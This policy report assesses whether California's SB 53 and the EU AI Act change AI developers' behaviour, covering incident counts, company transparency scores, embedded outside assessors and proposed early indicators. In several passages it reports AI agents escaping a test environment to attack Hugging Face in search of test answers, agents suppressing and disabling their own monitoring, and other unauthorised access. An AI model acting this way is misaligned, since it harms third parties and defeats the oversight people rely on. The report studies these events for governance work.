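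In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

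California's view was that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and comparing them with the attack shows how it could fall outside:

| What SB 53 counts | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
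| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Nowhere near either figure |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

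The first three kinds require harm that has already happened, so only the fourth could cover a near miss, such as an attack that hurt nobody. The fourth leaves open what counts as deception and how much a risk must increase to be material. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That seems closer to the fourth kind than the July attack does, and if it fits, California's first summary of incidents may include it.

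The same attack could therefore add one notification to an EU count and none to a Californian one. Comparing the two totals would make OpenAI look safer in California.

A lower threshold would help only if developers notice their own incidents. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If Hugging Face had missed it too, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under any definition. As with data breaches, if two developers have the same number of incidents, the one with poor monitoring will report fewer than the careful one.

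SB 53 has a second reporting channel that suits this kind of event better. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives the default schedule as every three months, though a developer can propose another reasonable one. The office should have received several summaries from each large developer during 2026. They are confidential, so the public can't check whether any of them covered the possibility of agents escaping from a test.

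### 27 incidents, more than 80, or thousands

OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the state's lawsuit. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events.

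| Source of the count | Incidents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, to the public | 27 |
| OpenAI, to California's investigators | more than 80 |
| Press reports on several companies, as the nonprofits describe them | thousands |
| California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53 | first summary due in January 2027 |

If the state's figures are right and both use the same definition of an incident, the public knew of at most a third of OpenAI's incidents. The definitions may well differ, since OpenAI might have given investigators a count of every agent that briefly reached the internet but told the public only about attacks on other organisations.

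The rise from dozens to thousands probably also reflects a harder search by the companies, which after July had good reason to check old test records for similar events. New York's auditors likewise found far more problems than the city had when they reviewed the same companies. An increase in reported incidents during 2027 could therefore mean that agents are escaping more often or that companies have become better at detecting escapes.

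The nonprofits' examples vary widely, which a single count would not show. They include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The false report might be the most likely to lead to injury, and the health database access is probably the worst breach of privacy. None of them would meet SB 53's definition unless somebody was hurt or the agent had deceived its developer.

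### The state sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued 47 days later. That is very fast compared with European data protection cases, but a lawsuit only begins the contested stage, which took years for WhatsApp.

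The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's duties to follow a safety framework and not to make misleading statements about it. But the complaint's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state may have chosen these laws for their remedies. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and return improperly obtained money, whereas SB 53 provides for a civil penalty.

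The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted every misleading statement to a customer, the total could be far higher. Either way, the suit is the most important safety enforcement action so far against a developer of advanced AI, and it wouldn't appear in a table of SB 53 penalties. The Commission opened its investigation into Grok under the DSA, so Europe's record has a similar gap.

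OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and that it has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. But the complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Whichever account is right, the dispute shows why a count of information requests, in California or Brussels, is of little use without some measure of how fully companies answer them.

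A group of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI demanding answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states had already sued the company over harm that its chatbot allegedly caused to children and adults. A count of all lawsuits against OpenAI would be much higher than a count of lawsuits about the safety of its most capable models.

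### Proposals that would change the numbers

SB 53 was meant to produce evidence as well as to control companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it and gives the state some power to check their claims, so that legislators can write better rules later. On this view, the absence of penalties is not a failure. However, a reporting threshold that excludes the Hugging Face attack is a serious failure, because incident reports are among the main kinds of evidence the law is supposed to produce. The report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

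Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that go much further than SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit how far companies use AI to build more powerful AI, and companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident. These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed two laws that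 prepare for independent checks. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

Independent testing would address the criticism that nobody verifies what companies claim. The wider reporting duty would make the incident count more useful, but new counts would not be comparable with earlier ones. If California reports no incidents for 2026 and 60 for 2028, the difference could come entirely from the new definition. The European proposal to narrow the reporting of data breaches would have the opposite effect, lowering the count. In either case, a fair comparison would have to apply one definition to both years, which for California requires keeping records of the incidents that fell below its old threshold.

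New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, according to Ziosi. The same few developers will probably have to report to several states, so adding up the states' totals would count some incidents more than once. If the states set different thresholds, an incident could also be counted in one state but not in another.

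## What AI companies' documents and practices show

AI companies publish safety frameworks, reports on new models and accounts of some incidents. Outsiders can read these without waiting for a regulator, and several research groups score them. The scores reflect developer behaviour more closely than a count of fines does, but most of them measure only what a company has written down.

### Scores built from public documents

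Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by material it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

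Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. A zero doesn't show that a company's weights were unprotected, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, and a company can have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A missing document is as ambiguous here as a missing notice about hiring tools was in New York. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making such commitments, what they did differently because of them. These reports would at least record each company's own guess at Y₀.

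*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an annual index of what companies disclose about their most important model, from training data to risks and use. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

Much of that drop could come from changes to the index, which kept only nine indicators unchanged, made others stricter and added some new companies. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, but the new indicators applied to them too. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are stronger evidence of a decline. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

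Each company could contest its draft score, and the corrections and new disclosures that followed raised scores by almost ten points on average. Anthropic withheld information on 27 indicators, writing that it was proprietary. Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers tamper with the data, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

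The scores also partly measure how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored about twice as high as those whose documents the researchers had to search. Eight of the 13 companies now described how they protected model weights, which Wan and colleagues credit partly to new disclosures made for the index. Asking companies about their measures therefore improved their documents, but this does not show whether their security improved.

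The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tries to grade a wider range of conduct in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and responses to incidents. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

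The evidence was mostly public material, plus survey answers from five of the nine companies. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's own positions, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. I would therefore trust the index more on whether a company has a framework than on the difference between a C and a C+.

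A company can also look worse for being open. Of the nine companies reviewed, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers reasonably criticised this, but the other eight may have done the same or worse, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

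METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, compares safety frameworks without grading them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the frameworks share, such as plans for internal and external oversight and procedures for updating the policy, and notes differences, such as xAI relying much more than most on scores in standard tests. METR rightly describes many of the shared elements as "intentions", since a document can establish what a company intends to do.

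The alternative is to test the models themselves. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a tracker launched by early December found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst. Such tests don't depend on what developers choose to publish, but they measure the released product, so they can't show how a developer handled the model before release.

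### Companies that signed the EU code and companies that didn't

Some companies refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so they serve as something like a comparison group. The table covers the eight companies that appear in both indexes, with signatures as Wan and colleagues recorded them in late 2025.

| Company | EU code | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 |
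|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 46 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Signed | 41 | C | C |
| OpenAI | Signed | 35 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | Signed | 18 | Not graded | F |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 14 | D | F |
| Meta | Refused | 31 | D | D+ |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 32 | D | F |
| Alibaba | Not signed | 26 | D- | D- |

Across all 13 companies in the Transparency Index, signatories (including xAI) scored 11.2 points higher on average than the rest. The code probably didn't cause this gap, because companies wrote their reports for the index in May and June 2025, before the code was finished. Wan and colleagues also believe the code didn't affect the scores. One of the index's leaders helped to write the code, so he had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

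The gap more likely reflects which companies were willing to sign, since those that already disclosed more had less to change. Any comparison of the two groups in 2027 will have to account for this initial difference.

Thirteen companies are also too few for a stable average. Leaving out IBM shrinks the gap to about four points, while leaving out the highest scorer in each group makes it about 12.

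The Safety Index allows a rough comparison over time, and its grades do not suggest that signing the code improved companies' safety practices. Between the two editions, Meta, which had refused to sign, was the only company whose grade rose. OpenAI slipped, and xAI, which had accepted only the safety part of the code, fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found nothing in xAI's framework that tied its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Mistral, which signed the whole code, came last.

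This isn't good evidence that signing is useless, because too much else changed. The summer edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the sexualised images that people made with Grok contributed heavily to xAI's failing grade for current harms. Signing the code also earns credit in the index, so the grades aren't independent of it. And Meta must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs. A company outside the code has to show its compliance some other way, which may give it more reason to document its practices.

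Meta's conduct has moved closer to the signatories'. It has published a fuller safety framework, and in February 2026 it was one of four companies that gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Meanwhile, xAI didn't return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

### Frameworks that grew longer and promised less

As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect. Google's framework now covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU code names, and Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the code shaped what Google wrote. The other four companies in the index had no published framework in June 2026. This is surprising for Mistral, which signed the code, but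 the AI Act requires little public disclosure, so Mistral may have an unpublished framework.

Two companies created separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, according to the news site TensorFeed. That was about three months after the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex accused OpenAI of breaking its existing framework, and about three months before the EU's enforcement powers began, so OpenAI could have been responding to either.

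The split between a company's legal document and its voluntary policy matters because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If only the legal document counts as the published framework, a company can weaken its voluntary policy without breaking the law, and SB 53 protects fewer promises against backtracking than it appears to. Nobody has tested this reading in court.

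Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had committed to a unilateral pause, but under its current policy it will only consider one, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

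Legal liability could be part of the reason. Once breaking a framework can lead to a $1 million penalty, a company has a motive to remove any promise it might not keep. If so, the law would have made frameworks more accurate but less ambitious. Both explanations could be true, but I think competition is the better one, because the new wording is about competitors and California's maximum penalty is tiny compared with what a pause would cost companies of this size.

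A count of published frameworks would have missed all of this and shown five companies complying. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding proposals failed. If so, much of the match between practice and law exists because legislators copied the companies.

The clearest changes to actual releases came from direct US government intervention, not from SB 53 or the AI Act. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its new model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive that cited national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that the model's capabilities could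 be assessed. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Neither intervention involved a fine.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. These assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

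Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to house outside assessors, so the practice changed without a rule requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The assessors are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

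In earlier work, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary by METR. Reading Anthropic's frameworks would not have revealed them. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review. Such a revision would be a small effect of outside scrutiny, but outsiders could check it by comparing the versions.

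The first big test of the new arrangement came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material.

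Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Relying on METR is still better than trusting Anthropic's own summary, but it is much weaker than having evidence that a second team could re-examine.

SE Gyges, a critic who writes an AI newsletter, thinks even this gives the arrangement too much credit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR holds. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

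The point about authority seems the strongest to me. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The point about independence is valid but harder to weigh, since few people without ties to the industry know how to evaluate such models. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, wants expert evaluators and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust any one team. Hugging Face also has an interest, because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

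The assessors' usefulness for judging whether rules work depends on what they report. If they only confirm that Anthropic has a procedure, they add little to the framework. They would add more by recording whether Anthropic delayed a model or released it anyway after a failed test, which only someone inside the company can reliably observe.

### Why companies tightened in the autumn of 2026

The obvious explanation for the assessors is the attack on Hugging Face in July and the incidents that came to light afterwards. Amodei made his commitment in September, as the debate over AI safety grew more heated. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of odd or worrying behaviour by its models that month (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

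But the practice began earlier. METR published its first outside review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in October 2025, nine months before the attack. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave it access to internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The incidents may well have sped up the practice and deepened the access, but they can't have started it.

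Even without a legal duty, government pressure is hard to rule out. Amodei made his commitment within about three weeks of the AI Office's requests for information, which covered outside evaluators' access. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary, but the same government had suspended Anthropic's model in June.

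Companies could also see stricter laws coming. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes American voters who want AI regulation, and a campaign fund set up to oppose it that reported no new donations for a quarter. In November, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, California's governor proposed independent testing of models. If that becomes law, Anthropic and OpenAI may already meet many of its requirements when it takes effect. The prospect of such a law may have been one reason for the assessors.

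There is some evidence that customers influence how transparent companies are. In the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reasons to ask questions, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. However, a difference between companies in one year doesn't explain a change in the autumn of 2026. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39, slightly below the average. Insurers and investors have similar reasons to ask questions, but their demands are usually private.

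Competition can weaken or strengthen companies' safety practices. It probably explains much of the retreat from pause pledges. It might also explain why OpenAI announced its assessors a month after Anthropic did, although OpenAI was under investigation by California's Attorney General at the time. Wan and colleagues noticed something similar in disclosure. They scored five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and all five landed in the middle of the index, perhaps because each wanted to avoid a bad ranking but saw little to gain from standing out.

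The cause affects how long the practice is likely to last. If OpenAI admitted assessors mainly to keep up with Anthropic, it would have less reason to keep them if Anthropic stopped, and both companies have already made other safety promises depend on what their competitors do. A legal duty to admit assessors would apply regardless of what competitors did.

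## Which measurements could show early that AI rules are working

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had this year, where these affected the EU, and how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers would be a better measure of behaviour change than the number of fines, but the public won't see them. A company would also describe a change prompted by the law in much the same words as one prompted by bad publicity.

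Outsiders need early indicators, which are measurements available within months that give some evidence of whether a rule is changing behaviour. Here, a rule is binding if it makes companies behave differently than they would have without it, and symbolic if it does not. An indicator is useful only if its result would probably be different under a binding rule than under a symbolic one.

### Nine candidate indicators

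| Indicator | Data source | Delay | How to game it | Under a binding rule | Under a symbolic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's technical staff per covered company | Budgets, job adverts, answers to parliaments | Months | Count lawyers or vacancies as technical staff | Grows with the number of companies and models | Stays flat as duties grow |
| Days from a known incident to a formal request | Press reports, regulators' announcements | Weeks | Send a quick, generic letter | Shortens from one incident to the next | Depends on how much press coverage the incident got |
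| Share of requests that companies answer fully | Regulators' files, rarely public | Months | Ask narrow questions, or reply with public documents | High, or rising after a second request | Low, or high because the questions are easy |
| Model evaluations that the regulator runs | Regulators' reports | About a year | Test only old or harmless models | Some find problems that the developer missed | None, or all confirm the developer's results |
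| Changes to a release after a regulator's question | Release notes, model reports, dated timelines | Weeks | Present planned changes as concessions | Follow the question and match it | Absent, or planned beforehand |
| Official incident reports as a share of incidents known from other sources | State and EU reports against press, court papers and outside assessors | Up to a year | Define incidents narrowly, or monitor less | Share rises | Share stays low |
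| Safety testing that ends before internal use begins | Model reports, outside assessors, confidential summaries sent to California | Each new model | Call early use a "pilot", or shorten the tests | Becomes normal, even for models the company never releases | Testing still ends just before public release |
| Gap between signatories of the EU code and other companies | Public indexes, tests of released models | Six months to a year | Sign the code and publish more documents | Non-signatories catch up | Gap stays, or closes because signatories slip |
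| Whistleblower reports | California's Attorney General, the AI Office | Up to a year | Narrow who qualifies, or discourage staff | Some lead to visible action | Hardly any, or many without result |

Staff numbers are easy to collect, but they describe the regulator rather than developer behaviour. They are mainly useful for ruling out effective enforcement, since a unit too small to read the replies it receives can't enforce much. The AI Office's enforcement unit has 36 people, and Christoph cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain for at least 160 by 2030. Steady growth towards that figure would mean about 75 by the end of 2027.

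The time from incident to request depends on which request is counted. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and the AI Office sent its general questions, some of them about security, 34 days later. News of requests about the incidents themselves came on 9 October, 80 days after the disclosure, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. California's subpoena came 71 days after the disclosure. A long delay can also mean that a company was cooperating. The Office sent the October requests after it had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

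Speed also matters little if the rule doesn't cover the conduct. The AI Act exempts research activities, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the experts are right, the Office could send requests promptly for years without any power to punish what it uncovers.

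Comparing official incident reports with other sources is more promising, because it measures something companies do. In September, for example, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May in which agents hijacked a German website, according to the local news site Mission Local. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, and journalists, victims and assessors independently find 20, eight of which the companies also reported. The companies then reported 40% of the incidents outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The true total is probably higher, because outsiders tend to find the large incidents that companies are also more likely to report.

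Testing before internal use matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. But counting risk assessments could reward the wrong behaviour. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously if it has to report only when it carries one out and the law sets no minimum. SB 53's duty to send California summaries of internal-use assessments has roughly this form.

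Whistleblower counts may be the hardest measure to interpret. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of whistleblower reports, according to the security firm ObjectSecurity. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices a problem may stay silent, so a low count could mean that companies are safe or that staff are afraid to report.

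Comparing signatories with non-signatories has a different weakness, since the AI Act binds both. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests. Non-signatories will therefore attract more enforcement even if they behave equally well, so the comparison has to use each group's conduct rather than the number of requests it receives.

### How much one observation should change a belief

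The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the rule is binding, divided by its probability if the rule is symbolic. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if binding) ÷ P(observation if symbolic)

Suppose an observer thinks a rule is equally likely to be binding or symbolic, and a company then alters a release after a regulator's question. In this invented example, the chance of this happening within a year is 60% if the rule is binding and 20% if it is symbolic, since companies sometimes alter releases for their own reasons. The change is three times as likely under a binding rule, so the observer should now be 75% confident that the rule is binding.

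The observer then learns that companies answered the regulator's requests on time. This has a 90% chance under a binding rule but also a 70% chance under a symbolic one, since replying on time takes little effort. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which raises the odds to 3.9 to 1 and confidence that the rule is binding to only about 79%.

Late replies would have been much stronger evidence than punctual ones. They have a 10% chance under a binding rule and a 30% chance under a symbolic one, so an observer who started at even odds would have lowered their confidence that the rule was binding to 25%. Punctual replies would raise it only to 56%. Duties that are easy to meet are therefore worth watching mainly for failures. A count of fines can be even less informative, because the strict and lax countries each imposed ten, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the observer's confidence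 unchanged.

The probability of an action under a symbolic rule has to include every other reason a company might take it. In August, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the law could have caused the pause. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company about a month earlier, and many companies would have been careful after that without any law. If the pause was 50% likely under a binding rule and 40% likely under a symbolic one, an observer who thought the rule had a 50% chance of being binding should raise that to 56%.

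### When one cause moves several indicators

If two observations are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, together they turn even odds into 9 to 1, or 90%. But suppose a company's board, alarmed by a scandal, delays a model and invites outside testers in a single decision. Anyone who knew about the delay could have predicted the testers, so the testers add no evidence, and the probability is still the 75% that the delay alone gives.

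Most real cases lie in between. Analysts can handle them by estimating how likely the second observation is given the first. If a company that has delayed a model would also invite testers 80% of the time under a binding rule and 60% under a symbolic one, inviting testers multiplies the odds that the rule is binding by 1.33 rather than 3. Confidence that the rule is binding then rises from 75% to 80%.

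The attack on Hugging Face led to the AI Office's October requests, California's subpoena and OpenAI's later disclosures, and it probably brought in outside assessors sooner. These four events are therefore not independent signs that the AI laws work. Better evidence would be companies changing their practice in a year without a scandal.

### Back-testing on the GDPR's first year

European regulators had nine months of GDPR statistics by February 2019, and researchers have since measured much of what companies were doing at the time, so it is possible to check how well similar indicators would have reflected company behaviour. The European Data Protection Board's *First overview on the implementation of the GDPR* reports fines totalling €55,955,871 from authorities in 11 countries. About €50 million of that was a single French fine on Google, which followed a complaint by noyb (Dataconomy,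 2019).

An optimist could have pointed out that a regulator had fined one of the world's largest companies within nine months. A pessimist could have replied that 20 of the 31 reporting countries had fined nobody. The Register's *Year 1 of GDPR* (2019) noted that the French regulator itself regarded 2019 as a transition year. Other indicators would have done better or worse:

| Indicator | Evidence by early 2019 | Likely reading then | Later evidence |
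|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' staff | Rose at most authorities, flat at eight, fell at one | Binding | Most authorities still said in 2023 that they lacked resources, and budgets did not predict the number of fines |
| Time to a formal step | Google fined within nine months, WhatsApp inquiry open within seven | Binding | WhatsApp's fine came in 2021 and was still unpaid in 2026 |
| Regulators' own checks | No joint investigations across borders | Symbolic | Authorities had written 1,436 draft cross-border decisions by late 2023 |
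| Changes to products | Websites cut outside vendors by 15% in a week | Binding | The average was back at its old level by December 2018 |
| Incident reports | 64,684 breach notifications | Binding | Companies had reported many breaches unnecessarily, and nobody knew how many they had left out |

The other four indicators had no usable counterpart. For example, nobody published how fully companies answered regulators, and companies kept private the impact assessments that the GDPR requires before risky processing.

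The regulators' own statistics were misleading. The Board called the absence of disputes between authorities "a good sign", although it conceded that few cross-border cases had finished (only six had). The authorities later argued over larger cases, and eight objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp. The number of procedures also rose too fast to reflect changes in companies' conduct. The Board's overview listed 45 procedures under the lead-authority system, but by 22 May the Board was reporting 205, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *The EDPB Publishes Updated Enforcement Figures*.

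Measurements of products worked best, but only when repeated. A single count of vendors in June 2018 would have suggested that the GDPR had changed websites, but a second count in December would have shown that most of the change had disappeared. Even two counts would have missed slow progress. Reject buttons on cookie banners were rare in September 2018, which looked like failure, but six years later they had spread to almost a third of the sites in the archive study. An early check can therefore show whether a rule has changed conduct so far, but it is a poor guide to the effects of later enforcement.

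### Checks for 2027

Anyone who interprets the results only after seeing them can make them fit either reading, so the table below states in advance the results expected if the rule binds and those expected if it is symbolic. The last column gives two invented probabilities of getting the result expected from a binding rule, first if the rule binds and then if it is symbolic. Results that fall between the two descriptions support neither reading.

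| When | Check | Counts for a binding rule | Counts for a symbolic rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | Formal EU proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic | Commission opens a case that covers internal testing | No case, or the Commission accepts that the research exemption applies | 85% / 70% |
| When California publishes its first summaries | Incidents under SB 53 | At least one report of an incident that injured nobody | No reports | 40% / 20% |
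| March, when the AI Board meets | Replies to the 2026 requests | AI Office publishes the share of full replies and has pursued the rest | No figure and no second requests | 50% / 25% |
| July | Dates in reports on new models | Testing ended before internal use for at least three quarters of models | Under half, or most reports omit the dates | 50% / 15% |
| 2 August, the deadline for older models | Missing training-data summaries | Most companies that lacked one have published it | Most have not | 90% / 60% |
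| September | Evaluations by the AI Office | At least one led to a change in a model or its safeguards | None led to a change | 40% / 5% |
| November | Official incident reports against other sources | Reports cover over half of the incidents that outsiders found | Under a quarter | 45% / 15% |
| December | Signatories and non-signatories | Non-signatories improve while signatories hold steady | Gap stays, or signatories slip | 40% / 20% |

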